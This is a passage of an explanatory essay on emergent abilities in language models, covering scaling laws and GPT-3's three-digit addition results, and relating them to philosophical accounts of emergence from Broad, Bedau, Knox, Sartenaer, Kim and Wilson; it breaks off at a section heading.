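# Explanatory and causal novelty in the emergent abilities of language models

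## What does it mean to call an ability of a language model emergent?

In research on artificial intelligence, an emergent ability is one that small language models lack and larger ones have. This usage is only a few years old. Philosophers have written about emergence since the 1870s, and they use the word for a feature of a whole that depends on the whole's parts but is somewhat independent of them. People who write about language models often switch between the two meanings, which makes a steep line on a graph look like evidence for a new kind of thing. Whether the graph supports that conclusion depends on how researchers drew it and on what kind of novelty the writer means.

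### Language models, loss and scale

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The function is a neural network, made up of simple arithmetic units with numerical weights on the connections between them. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion of these weights, also called parameters.

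The weights start as random numbers. During training, a program feeds text to the network, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and nudges every weight in the direction that would have improved the prediction. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer that nobody types in the fact that apples grow on trees. Programmers choose the network's layout and the training procedure, then test the finished network to find out what it can do.

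Training lowers a quantity called the loss. For a single token, the loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This is zero if $p$ is one and large if $p$ is close to zero. The pre-training loss is the average of this per-token loss over a large body of text.

Scale means the number of parameters, the amount of training text, or the computation used in training, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOPs), or single steps of arithmetic. The loss falls very regularly as scale increases, and such a regularity is called a scaling law. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, describe the pattern as a power law. For computation $C$ it has the form $L = aC^{-b}$, with $a$ and $b$ fitted to the data, so each doubling of computation multiplies the loss by the same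 factor. The loss cannot keep falling this way forever, since text has some unpredictability that no model can remove. Scaling laws are commercially valuable because a developer can train a few small models and forecast the loss of a much bigger one before paying for it.

Forecasting a bigger model's loss is different from forecasting what it will be able to do. Researchers measure abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. BIG-Bench is a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 benchmarks, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. According to *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), the loss correlates with usefulness on average across many tasks, but largely does not predict when a particular skill will appear. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict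 for one day than for a season. Any one task covers only a small part of the text a model might have to continue, so the score on it can change abruptly while the average over all that text changes smoothly.

### Three-digit addition

The standard example of such a jump is three-digit addition. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models of broadly the same design, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and tested them all on the same 2,000 problems. They drew both numbers at random from 0 to 999 and asked each question in plain English, such as "What is 556 plus 497?". In the main version of the test, each prompt began with some solved examples, a technique called few-shot prompting. The models' weights stayed fixed during the test, and an answer counted only if it was exactly right.

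In Ganguli and colleagues' summary of the scores, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the model with 13 billion got 8%, and the model with 175 billion got 80%. Blind guessing would be right at most about once in a thousand tries, which is how often the most likely sum, 999, comes up. The small models scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes before scores rose sharply.

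To check for memorisation, Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 test problems, in two written forms, and found 17. They also noticed that wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which looks like an error in calculation rather than recall. Their search could have missed sums in other formats, such as tables, but 17 matches are far too few to explain a score of 80%.

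A more serious limitation is that the series has too few models. It has none between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a thirteenfold gap, and the whole rise from 8% to 80% occurs within that gap. The two endpoints are therefore consistent with either a steady climb or a sudden jump.

These models are also old. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) includes tests of several later models on simple addition, with no special training in arithmetic. LLaMA 3 with 8 billion parameters got every problem right, OLMo 2 with 7 billion got 99%, and Gemma 2 with 9 billion got 98.5%. The problems differ from those used in 2020, so the scores are not exactly comparable, but models about a twentieth of GPT-3's size now add almost perfectly. The change seen between 13 and 175 billion parameters in 2020 therefore does not show how many parameters a model needs for addition.

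### Wei and colleagues' definition

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) classed addition and dozens of other cases as emergent abilities. They counted an ability as emergent when smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. According to *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences, other works have cited the paper more than 5,500 times.

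Taken alone, the definition is far too broad. CSET points out that a professional basketball player has abilities he lacked at the age of five, yet he gained them through many small improvements. Wei and colleagues clearly want something narrower, and elsewhere in the paper they add two features. The first is sharpness, which means that the score stays near chance until the models reach some critical scale and then rises well above it. They call this a "phase transition", a term from physics for a dramatic change in a system's overall behaviour. The second is unpredictability. Someone extrapolating only from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the larger model's score.

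The Word in Context benchmark, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is a good illustration of how a forecast can go wrong. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it when the prompt contained a single example. Brown and colleagues suspected the design of the model, which works through text in one direction only, and suggested building one of similar size that works in both. Then Google's PaLM, a one-directional model with 540 billion parameters, rose above chance. Wei and colleagues conclude that more scale was enough. (PaLM differed from GPT-3 in other ways too, so this is weaker than a controlled experiment would be.)

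On this definition, an ability is unpredictable only relative to one method of prediction, which is extending the curve of smaller models' scores. A different measurement of those models might still have predicted it. Wei and colleagues point out that a scoring rule that gives no credit for partly correct answers can make steady gains look like a jump, and others later used this point to argue against the whole idea of emergent abilities.

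They also do not claim that an ability has a fixed threshold. On BIG-Bench's arithmetic test, which mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, GPT-3's performance rises sharply at 13 billion parameters, and that of Google's LaMDA only at 68 billion. On 14 other BIG-Bench tasks, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Better training data and differences in design are probably the reasons, but nobody has run the expensive experiments needed to confirm this. "Larger" is also ambiguous, since DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of the company's earlier model Gopher but took similar computation to train. A statement such as "addition emerges at 13 billion parameters" therefore describes only one family of models, trained in one way.

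### Other uses of the word

Many researchers call an ability emergent simply because nobody trained the model to have it. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, found this usage in work on analogical reasoning, legal reasoning and the understanding of numbers. Pre-training only teaches a model to predict the next token, so everything else it can do is a by-product. CSET accepts that every ability of a neural network is therefore emergent in this broad sense.

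An ability that nobody trained for may well improve gradually as models get larger. Brown and colleagues asked their models to recover words with a stray punctuation mark or space between adjacent letters. The training text is unlikely to have contained much practice at this, although they could not rule it out. The largest model recovered about two thirds of the words, and scores across their set of word puzzles generally rose smoothly with size, though Wei and colleagues report a jump on a different unscrambling test, from BIG-Bench. Wei and colleagues also point out that scores rose smoothly with scale on TriviaQA, a benchmark of trivia questions on which GPT-3 beat models built for the task, so this ability need not count as emergent by their definition.

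Krakauer and colleagues would rather define emergence by what forms inside the network, by analogy with physics. One can describe a fluid by the position and momentum of each molecule, or by a few bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass. The bulk quantities are enough to predict how the fluid will behave, so the molecular details add nothing to the prediction. Replacing many detailed variables with a few summary ones is called coarse-graining, and the summary is said to screen off the details. Krakauer and colleagues would call an ability emergent only if training had produced such summaries inside the network and success at the task accompanied them. They do not require sudden change, and they hold that abrupt gains on benchmarks have little to do with emergence in any technical sense.

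In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) find no agreed definition and lean towards this last view. They count 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue and report that most have not yet been tested for a compact internal mechanism. For example, GPT-3's addition score rose steeply, and OpenAI had not set out to teach the model to add. But accuracy scores cannot show whether the network contains anything like a procedure for adding, so researchers would have to examine its internals.

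Wei and colleagues' usage of "emergent ability" is the most common in the field, so it makes sense to keep the term for that meaning and describe the others in different words.

### Dependence and autonomy

Wei and colleagues trace their definition to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", but Anderson was writing about a system and its parts, whereas they compare separate systems. Anderson argued that a large collection of particles behaves in ways that one cannot work out by extrapolating from a few, and that understanding this behavior takes new research at its own level. The 13-billion-parameter model is not a part of the 175-billion-parameter model, and OpenAI trained the two separately. A curve through their scores relates one network to another and gives no direct information about how either network's abilities relate to its own weights.

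Philosophers use "emergence" to describe how a whole relates to its own parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* defines the general notion as a combination of dependence and autonomy. A tornado, for example, depends at every moment on the dust, the debris and ultimately the particles that make it up. Yet it would be the same tornado with different dust in it, and people can understand tornadoes fairly well without knowing any particle physics. The dependence distinguishes emergence from an extreme dualism, on which some things exist independently of their physical components, and the autonomy distinguishes it from reductionism, on which the whole has no standing of its own.

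The dependence that emergence requires is easy to establish for a language model, because the weights, the text of the prompt and the rules of arithmetic together determine the probabilities for the next token. Any real dispute has to be about autonomy, which can mean quite different things.

A whole has explanatory novelty, or autonomy in how it is explained, when explaining its behaviour takes concepts or derivations that an account of its parts does not readily supply. For example, a list of particles does not readily supply the idea of a funnel. The parts may still cause all of the whole's behaviour.

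Causal novelty is the stronger claim that a whole has causal powers that its parts and their arrangement do not have. If those powers are fundamentally new and have physical effects, they conflict with causal closure, the thesis that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. Many philosophers reject such powers for that reason.

Philosophers use "weak emergence" for the view that a whole has some autonomy but no fundamentally new power, and "strong emergence" for the view that something about the whole is fundamentally new, usually a power. CSET rules out strong emergence for neural networks in a footnote, without giving an argument. That may well be right, but a graph of benchmark scores could not show whether neural networks are strongly emergent.

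A case like addition therefore raises two questions, and answering one does not settle the other. The first is what shape the curve of ability against scale has, after accounting for how researchers scored the ability. The second is whether the ability is new relative to the network that has it and, if so, whether the novelty is explanatory or causal.

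## When does a whole need an explanation that its parts do not supply?

A whole can have a property that none of its parts has. *Sixteen Years Later*, Sartenaer's paper sorting out the different meanings of emergence, gives the example of a thousand one-kilogram bricks that make a one-ton wall. No brick weighs a ton, but we can work out the wall's weight by adding up the weights of the bricks. If this counted as novelty, almost everything with parts would have novel properties.

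A whole is explanatorily novel only if explaining it requires something that an account of its parts does not readily supply. Philosophers disagree about what that is. For C. D. Broad it was an extra law of nature, for Mark Bedau it is a step-by-step simulation, and for Eleanor Knox it is a better choice of variables.

### Deduction from the parts

Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, tried to clear up a dispute among biologists over whether physics and chemistry can fully account for living things. Mechanists thought they could, while some vitalists believed that organisms contain a special non-material ingredient. Broad wanted a position between these two, so he described a kind of whole that has no such ingredient but still behaves in a way of its own.

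On Broad's criterion, the characteristic properties of a whole are emergent if nobody could deduce them, "even in theory", from complete knowledge of its parts in isolation or in wholes with other arrangements. The parts and their arrangement still determine the whole's properties, in the sense that any other whole with the same parts in the same arrangement will have the same properties.

The words about other wholes are essential because, as Broad pointed out, knowledge of the separate parts is never enough to predict what a whole will do. Suppose two taps each deliver a known amount of water per minute when running alone. Together they may not deliver the sum. If they share a pipe, each may run more slowly when both are open, and if one runs hot and the other cold, the volume changes when the water mixes. A prediction always also needs a law of composition, a rule for combining the separate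 behaviours. People overlook this in mechanics because the rule there (add the forces as vectors) is so familiar, but it took experiments to establish it.

Clocks and silver chloride therefore both need a law of composition, but they differ in where one can learn it. Someone who has never seen a clock can work out how it will run from a description of its construction, because the rules for springs and wheels can be learned from other things. As far as Broad knew in 1925, chemists could discover the properties of silver chloride only by examining samples of it, however much they studied silver, chlorine and their other compounds. He called the law connecting the compound with its elements "unique and ultimate", meaning that it was neither a special case of a general law about compounds nor the result of combining a general law about silver compounds with another about chlorine compounds.

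The criterion tests what someone could know, but Broad meant it to identify a fact about the world, namely that certain laws about wholes are basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as an epistemological criterion for a metaphysical condition. If the law for silver chloride is basic, even a perfectly informed chemist who had never come across the substance could not deduce its properties. It is much riskier to infer that the law is basic from an actual failure to deduce those properties, since the chemist may just not know enough or be unable to do the mathematics.

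Broad repeatedly qualified this with "so far as we know". Quantum mechanics soon began to explain chemical bonds through the behaviour of electrons and nuclei, and the Stanford Encyclopedia lists quantum chemistry among the developments that made his view less popular. If the properties of silver chloride follow from general laws about electrons and nuclei, they did not meet his criterion even in 1925.

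Whether a whole can be deduced from its parts also depends on what counts as knowledge of the parts. Broad noticed that silver's properties could be taken to include combining with chlorine to form a compound with certain features. Anyone who knew all of silver's properties in this sense could "deduce" everything about silver chloride, because those properties would already include it. Excluding knowledge of the whole in question prevents this, but excluding knowledge of all other wholes too would make even a clock count as emergent.

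Broad admitted he had no conclusive example, and claimed only that his theory was logically possible and had a good deal in its favour. *The philosophical complaint against emergence* accepts that the theory is coherent but questions whether Broad showed that emergent properties could really exist, since a description can be consistent and still describe something impossible.

### Derivation only by simulation

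Bedau's 1997 paper "Weak Emergence" defines a kind of emergence for systems in which everything about the whole follows from the parts. Bedau calls a state of the whole weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the parts and their initial and external conditions, but only by simulation. A simulation works out the state of every part at each step from the states at the step before.

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life illustrates this idea. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update at the same time by a fixed rule. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive at the next step. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step.

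In Conway's Game of Life, we can predict what some patterns will do without simulating every step. In a square of four live cells on an otherwise empty grid, each live cell has three live neighbours and so survives. No dead cell has more than two live neighbours, which is too few for it to become live, so the square never changes. A five-cell pattern called the glider takes slightly more work. After four steps the same shape reappears one cell further along the diagonal, so after four million steps on an empty grid it will have moved a million cells.

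The R-pentomino also has just five live cells, but it grows into a large, messy pattern that settles only after 1,103 steps, with some gliders still flying away from it. The only known way to get 1,103 from the five starting cells is to run the rule. So the time it takes to settle appears to be weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, even though the rule is short and deterministic.

"Appears" is needed because Bedau's definition depends on which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. No program can correctly report, for every possible starting pattern, whether the pattern will eventually die out. The Game of Life can imitate any computer, so such a program would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. But this proof is about all patterns taken together, so it doesn't rule out a shortcut for the R-pentomino in particular. The claim that none exists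 rests on people having failed to find one.

Bedau's criterion also covers many properties that nobody would want to call autonomous. It presumably takes a simulation to find out whether the R-pentomino has an even or odd number of live cells at step 1,000, just as it does to find the settling time. A simulation is also a rather poor explanation. Someone who runs it learns that the pattern settles at step 1,103 and can trace every cell along the way, but may still have no idea why it didn't settle at step 900.

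Bedau's use of "weak emergence" is also confusing, because philosophers more often use the term for any autonomy that involves no fundamentally new power. A tornado can have such autonomy whether or not predicting it requires a simulation. The term should keep this broader meaning, and Bedau's narrower one would be clearer if called "derivability only by simulation."

### A change of variables

Knox (2012) argues in *Abstraction and its Limits* that, contrary to a common view, a higher-level explanation can be more than the detailed explanation with the irrelevant details removed, because a change of variables can add something new. Her main example there comes from the physics of phase transitions, but she uses a much simpler one in a chapter of *Levels of Explanation*, edited by Robertson and Wilson (2024).

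Two equal masses $m$ sit in a line between two walls. One spring joins the left mass to the left wall, another joins the right mass to the right wall, and a third joins the masses to each other. In the simplest version all three springs have the same stiffness $k$. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the distances of the left and right masses from their resting positions, counting movement to the right as positive. Each mass feels a pull from its wall spring and another from the middle spring, so

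$$m\ddot{x}_1 = -kx_1 - k(x_1 - x_2)$$

$$m\ddot{x}_2 = -kx_2 - k(x_2 - x_1)$$

where two dots mean acceleration. Each equation contains both positions, so neither mass's motion can be worked out separately. But adding the equations makes the middle-spring terms cancel, and subtracting the second from the first makes them double up:

$$m(\ddot{x}_1 + \ddot{x}_2) = -k(x_1 + x_2)$$

$$m(\ddot{x}_1 - \ddot{x}_2) = -3k(x_1 - x_2)$$

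Now each equation has only one unknown, the sum in one case and the difference in the other. Both have the same form as the equation for a single mass on a spring, with squared angular frequencies of $k/m$ for the sum and $3k/m$ for the difference. The middle spring explains the difference in frequency. It keeps its length when the masses move together, so it exerts no extra force. When they move in opposite directions by equal amounts, it changes length by twice as much as either wall spring, so the force on each mass is three times as large.

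Suppose someone wants to explain how the squeezing of the middle spring, $x_1 - x_2$, changes over time. In one case, we release the left mass 1 cm to the right of its resting position and the right mass at its resting position. In another, we release them 3 cm and 2 cm to the right. The masses move quite differently in the two cases, but the middle spring goes through exactly the same changes, because the difference starts at 1 cm in both and the sum of the displacements has no effect on it.

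The explanation does remove detail, since it ignores the sum, but this detail can be removed only after the change of variables. In the original description, dropping $x_2$ makes the equation for $x_1$ useless, and rounding both positions leaves the same coupled problem with less precision. The change of variables separates out the sum, which one can then drop without losing anything that bears on the squeezing.

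Knox's kind of novelty differs from both of the earlier criteria. The spring system fails Broad's test because the new equations follow from the old ones in a line of algebra. It also fails Bedau's, because the solutions are cosine waves and one can calculate the positions at any future time without calculating those in between. Knox's kind of novelty is often a shortcut of the kind that Bedau's criterion rules out. The glider is closer to her idea than the R-pentomino is, since treating it as one moving object lets a person predict where it will be, even though the game's rule is stated only in terms of cells, not motion.

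Knox thinks a new level of description has to be robust as well as novel, meaning that it stays the same when many of the underlying details vary. She does not claim that two masses and three springs make a new level. The distance between the masses was an obvious quantity to look at from the start, and any small change in either position changes it.

Robustness is easy to achieve without novelty, however. Katie Robertson, one of the book's editors, gives the example of an engineer working out whether the passengers will survive a car crash at 30 miles an hour. The weight of the car in grams is relevant, but once the engineer knows it to the nearest kilogram, the grams add nothing. Robertson defines this kind of autonomy in terms of probability. On its own, a detail $b$ is relevant to an outcome $A$, so that $P(A|b) > P(A)$, but it makes no difference once the summary $B$ is known, so that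 $P(A|B \,\&\, b) = P(A|B)$. The summary is then said to screen off the detail. Rounding to the nearest kilogram passes this test, but nobody thinks it creates a new level of reality.

Crystals are a better example because they have a description that is both novel and robust. Describing a crystal atom by atom takes about $10^{26}$ displacements. Changing to the crystal's patterns of vibration, and then making further approximations, gives a description in terms of phonons, which behave much like particles. The phonon description is novel in the same way as the sum and difference of the two masses.

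Knox (2017), in *Novel Explanation in the Special Sciences*, extends the idea to biology, and her later chapter gives the example of a lobster, which grinds its food with three internal teeth controlled by a circuit of about ten nerve cells. The circuit has two main patterns. In one, the teeth squeeze together, and in the other, the two side teeth move in opposition to the middle one to cut and grind. We can explain how a lobster copes with tough food by saying that the food stimulates a receptor, which switches the circuit to cutting and grinding. This explanation needs only one variable with two values, and the patterns survive many changes in the individual cells. This example is less secure than the spring case, because Knox gives no equations linking the cells to the patterns. She argues that it would be implausible to think none exist for so small a circuit.

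### Theoretical, explanatory and causal emergence

Sartenaer's classification of emergence helps to compare these accounts. He reasons that any emergent thing must be continuous with its basis in one respect and discontinuous with it in another, since being both in the same respect would be a contradiction. He then distinguishes kinds of emergence by the respect in which the emergent thing is discontinuous with its basis.

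In theoretical emergence, the theory of the whole does not follow logically from theories of the parts. Explanatory emergence is more demanding, because even full knowledge of how the parts behave must fail to adequately explain how the whole behaves. In both cases, the whole's powers still come from its parts. Causal emergence involves causal novelty because the whole has powers that do not come from its parts, even though it consists only of material parts.

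Eyes plausibly illustrate theoretical emergence without explanatory emergence. Natural selection favours animals that can see, whatever their eyes are made of, and has produced eyes with very different designs. Because no single physical structure corresponds to "eye", it is hard to derive general laws about eyes from laws about lenses and cells. Yet a biologist can explain how any particular eye works from its parts. Sartenaer connects theoretical emergence with this kind of selection.

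He places Broad close to causal emergence, even though Broad states his criterion in terms of deduction. This is fair, since Broad thought deduction failed because the whole obeyed a basic law of its own. Whether such wholes could exist is a question about causal powers and needs separate treatment.

Bedau and Knox seem nearest to explanatory emergence, because they ask what it takes to explain a whole whose powers come from its parts. Read strictly, though, Sartenaer's definition excludes them. A simulation derives the R-pentomino's behaviour from the rule, and one line of algebra derives the sum and difference equations from the equations for the two masses. Explanatory novelty is therefore a weaker requirement than explanatory emergence. It requires only that the parts do not *readily* supply the concept or derivation, even if they supply it in the end.

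### Is the novelty only in the knower?

One objection to "readily" is that some people easily supply explanations that others may never manage, so perhaps this kind of novelty reflects the limits of whoever is doing the explaining. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim took a similar view in 1948. They argued that a property is emergent only relative to the theories available at a given time, and silver chloride seems to support their view.

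Broad can answer that his criterion concerns complete knowledge, which chemists in 1925 didn't have. That protects the criterion but makes it nearly impossible to apply, since nobody can be sure that a failed deduction would still fail with complete knowledge.

Bedau has a better answer. A faster computer finishes a simulation sooner, but it still has to go through the steps, and if no shorter derivation exists, that is a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on anyone's intelligence. A critic could still ask why the length of a derivation should matter, except to someone with limited time. This objection seems right, so Bedau's answer is only partly successful. It shows that the length is objective, but the reason for caring about it may still depend on our limits.

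Knox answers that the dependence is part of the world. A being with unlimited powers of calculation could predict every value of $x_1$ and $x_2$ correctly without ever thinking about their difference. Shifting both masses by the same amount would still leave the middle spring unchanged, and the being could overlook this fact about what the squeezing depends on.

Surprise does depend on the knower. Jeremy Butterfield, a philosopher of physics, treats a feature as novel if it is surprising in light of the lower-level description, so the objection succeeds against his definition, because the same feature can be novel to a student and familiar to the lecturer. Knox's definition still depends partly on the knower, who must judge how far a variable is from the original description (she concedes that the distance between two masses isn't very far from it). That seems tolerable for a notion about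 explanation, since explanations are for people who want to understand something. It would be a serious problem for anyone who tried to infer a new causal power from the difficulty of finding an explanation.

### Does the word explain anything?

Another complaint is that "emergence" is merely a label for what we can't explain. If a chemist can't say why a compound has its properties, calling them emergent doesn't help. Some early emergentists came close to accepting this. Samuel Alexander wrote in 1920 that emergent qualities admit no explanation and should be accepted with "natural piety". Sartenaer takes the complaint seriously and calls it the positivity challenge. He says we learn little about what emergence is by defining it as a failure of prediction or reduction.

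Sartenaer's own solution is to define each kind by two relations, one from the parts up to the whole and one from the whole down to the parts. In explanatory emergence, the parts constitute the whole, and the whole constrains how they behave by setting the conditions under which they exercise the powers they already have. It does this without pushing on them or transferring energy. This definition is at least positive, but he only sketches what such a constraint is and says that philosophers still lack a full account of it. For causal emergence, he accepts that the upward relation is a brute fact, which is more or less what the complaint was about.

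The spring example deals with the complaint more directly. One can write down the new variable, give the equation it obeys, and say what it explains and which facts turn out not to matter. The critics are right that the word "emergent" explains nothing here, since the variable and its equation do all the explaining, but they are wrong if they conclude that the word never refers to anything. It is reasonable to ask anyone who calls a property emergent to name the higher-level variable and say what it helps to predict or explain. A physicist can do this in detail for phonons. For silver chloride in 1925, Broad could say only that there was a law and that chemists would have to learn it from samples.

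## When does a whole have causal powers that its parts lack?

A whole has a novel causal power only if its parts lack that power even when arranged to form the whole. A brick wall can hold up a roof and no single brick can, but this is not causal novelty, because the bricks mortared together are the wall, so they can hold up the roof too.

*Précis of Metaphysical Emergence* (Jessica Wilson, 2024) uses "power" in a modest sense, for the contribution a feature makes to bringing about an effect in given circumstances. A magnet attracts pins because it is magnetic and falls when dropped because it has mass, so the two features give it different powers. Even someone who thinks causation is nothing more than regularity can say that a feature has a power, meaning that a certain regularity holds whenever something with that feature is in the right circumstances.

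The difficulty of deriving a whole's behaviour, which interested Broad and Bedau, does not settle whether the whole has a new power in this sense. The usefulness of a new variable, which interested Knox, does not settle it either. For example, the sum and difference of the two masses' positions obey simple equations of their own, but the same three springs still exert all the forces.

### Supervenience and causal closure

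Philosophers often use the concept of supervenience to describe how a whole depends on its parts. One family of properties supervenes on another if things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. In the Game of Life, whether a grid contains a square of four live cells supervenes on which cells are alive. Two grids with the same live cells cannot differ in whether they contain such a square, although many different grids contain one.

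The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more exact definition from a 1984 paper by Jaegwon Kim. Properties in family $A$ supervene on properties in family $B$ if

$$\Box\,\forall x\,\forall F\in A\,\bigl[Fx \rightarrow \exists G\in B\,\bigl(Gx \wedge \Box\,\forall y\,(Gy\rightarrow Fy)\bigr)\bigr]$$

where the box means "necessarily". In words, anything with a property $F$ from the first family must have some property $G$ from the second, and anything else with $G$ must have $F$ as well.

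"Necessarily" can refer to metaphysical or nomological necessity. The square of live cells exists whenever those four cells are alive, whatever the rules of the game, so the connection between them is metaphysically necessary. Nomological necessity is weaker because it holds only given the actual laws of nature. If a brain state always came with pain, but only because a law connected the two, the same brain state might have occurred without pain under different laws.

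Some philosophers, including David Chalmers, distinguish weak from strong emergence by saying that a weakly emergent feature supervenes with metaphysical necessity and a strongly emergent one only with nomological necessity. But on some views, things could not have obeyed different laws and still been the same kinds of thing. On those views even a fundamentally new feature would supervene with metaphysical necessity, so this test would not identify it as strongly emergent. Supervenience also means only that two sets of properties vary together, which leaves open which of them has causal powers.

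Causal closure is the thesis that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. If it is true, tracing the movement of a hand back through muscles, nerves and ions will never lead to an event that lacked sufficient physical causes. Weak emergence is compatible with closure, but strong emergence usually isn't, because its new powers would affect physical things.

Epiphenomenalism about conscious experience holds that the way red looks to someone is a fundamentally new feature of the world that has no effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia counts some versions of this view as strong emergence. These versions are consistent with closure, but they are not examples of causal novelty because the new feature causes nothing.

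Closure allows a physical effect to have a nonphysical cause as well as a physical one. A hand might move because of some ions and also because its owner was thirsty. Kim tries to rule this out in his best-known argument.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Stephen Yablo, in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, introduces the argument with a boy from a Ray Bradbury novel. At dawn the boy climbs to the top of his grandparents' house and orders the town to wake up. Windows light up and the courthouse clock booms. The boy feels as if he is conducting an orchestra, but the clock's machinery had already guaranteed the boom. The example illustrates what Yablo calls the exclusion principle, that $X$ is causally irrelevant to an outcome if factors distinct from $X$ already guarantee it.

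Kim's argument threatens to put our own thoughts in the boy's position. In Wilson's presentation it has five main premises, which I will state for thirst:

1. Dependence: thirst depends on a state of the brain that occurs at the same time.
2. Reality: thirst and the brain state are both real.
3. Efficacy: thirst causes things.
4. Distinctness: thirst is not the same thing as the brain state.
5. Closure: every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.

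Suppose first that the thirst, $S$, causes a hand to reach for a glass, $P^*$. By closure, $P^*$ also has a sufficient physical cause, and the brain state, $P$, is the obvious candidate. Since $S$ and $P$ are both real and distinct, the reaching has two sufficient causes.

Now suppose the thirst causes another mental state, $S^*$, such as a desire for a drink. By dependence, $S^*$ has its own brain state, which we can call $P^*$ this time. By closure, $P^*$ has a physical cause, again plausibly $P$. But $P^*$ is sufficient for $S^*$, so by causing $P^*$, $P$ also causes $S^*$. The desire then also has two sufficient causes, the thirst and $P$, even though the thirst seemed to affect only another mental state and nothing physical.

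Effects sometimes have two sufficient causes. Two people might throw stones at a window and hit it at the same instant, for example. But it would be very odd if this happened every time anyone drank because they were thirsty. Kim therefore adds the premise that such coincidences are not widespread. His premises then conflict, so he rejects the one that says the thirst and the brain state are distinct, and identifies the two. If they are distinct, the thirst looks redundant, because the brain state would have been enough to cause the drinking.

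The argument applies equally to things without minds, such as a tornado that flattens a barn, where $S$ is the tornado and $P$ is its air and dust. Some critics take this as a sign that the argument proves too much. If physics has no lowest level, the argument would seem to deprive every level of causal power in turn, so that nothing would cause anything.

Wilson sorts the responses by the premise each one rejects:

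| Position | What it rejects | What it implies about thirst |
|---|---|---|
| Substance dualism | Dependence | Thirst does not depend on the brain in the required way |
| Eliminativism | Reality | There is no such thing as thirst |
| Epiphenomenalism | Efficacy | Thirst is real but causes nothing |
| Reductive physicalism | Distinctness | Thirst is the brain state |
| Strong emergentism | Closure | Thirst contributes something that the brain's physics does not |
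| Weak emergentism | The ban on widespread double causes | Thirst and the brain state both cause the reaching, harmlessly |

Only the last two rows keep thirst real, dependent, distinct and effective, so these are the two ways to be an emergentist in the full sense. Kim (2006) observed that "emergence" sounds uplifting and "reduction" constrictive. The table helps correct for those connotations by showing that either kind of emergentist has to give up something that seemed plausible.

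### Wilson's two schemas

Wilson argues that the two surviving positions correspond to two relations between sets of powers. She compares the powers that a higher-level feature $S$ has on a particular occasion with those of the feature $P$ on which it depends. $P$ belongs to the whole arrangement of parts, so the wall's ability to hold up a roof is already one of $P$'s powers.

$S$ is strongly emergent if it depends on $P$ and has at least one power that $P$ does not have. $S$ is weakly emergent if it depends on $P$ and has some, but not all, of $P$'s powers. Writing $\text{pow}(S)$ for the set of powers that $S$ has, the two conditions are

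$$\text{Strong: } \text{pow}(S) \not\subseteq \text{pow}(P) \qquad\qquad \text{Weak: } \varnothing \neq \text{pow}(S) \subsetneq \text{pow}(P)$$

A feature $S$ with exactly the same powers as its base $P$ would have no causal role of its own, and with no powers it would be epiphenomenal. Wilson concludes that a feature can be causally autonomous only if it has a power its base lacks or has fewer powers than its base.

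The strong schema answers Kim because the thirst can do something the brain state cannot. This holds even if the thirst's only new power is to cause a desire. If closure were true, the brain state would cause the desire by causing the desire's physical base, so the thirst's power to cause it would not be new.

The weak schema is less intuitive because having fewer powers sounds like a disadvantage. Suppose a particular pattern of firing in the brain has the power to make a hand reach for a glass and the power to produce one exact reading on an electrode. Thirst has only the first power, because the person could have been just as thirsty with a slightly different pattern and a different reading. When the hand moves, a single power produces the movement, and it belongs to both the thirst and the brain state, so there is no coincidence to explain. Similarly, a doorbell is pressed only once when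 a finger and the hand it belongs to both press it.

The example of two masses on springs shows how little the weak schema requires. Moving the masses by 1 cm and 0 cm squeezes the middle spring as much as moving them by 3 cm and 2 cm, but the second arrangement pulls three times as hard on the left wall. So the squeezing of the middle spring has some of the powers of the full arrangement and lacks others.

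The squeezing might not be weakly emergent but just another low-level feature, distinct from the two positions taken together but no less basic. In response to this type of objection, Wilson offers two ways of deciding what belongs to the lower level. One includes simple relations among lower-level things, which seems to cover a distance between masses. The other includes only what the lower-level laws can take as input, which seems to exclude the distance, since the original equations of motion need both positions. The two methods therefore appear to disagree about the squeezing. I would not count that against the schema, because Knox also thought this a marginal case, but it does mean that having a subset of powers can amount to very little.

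A more general objection is based on parsimony. The weak emergentist agrees that the physical facts fix everything else, so, the objection goes, we could say that only physical things exist and that "thirst" is a convenient way of grouping brain states. Wilson replies that science and ordinary experience give us reasons to take such features at face value, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants to remove them. This seems a fair defence of someone who already believes in weak emergence, but it will not persuade someone who wants the shortest possible list of what exists. No experiment will settle the matter, because both sides expect the same effects in every circumstance.

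### The pigeon and the scarlet patch

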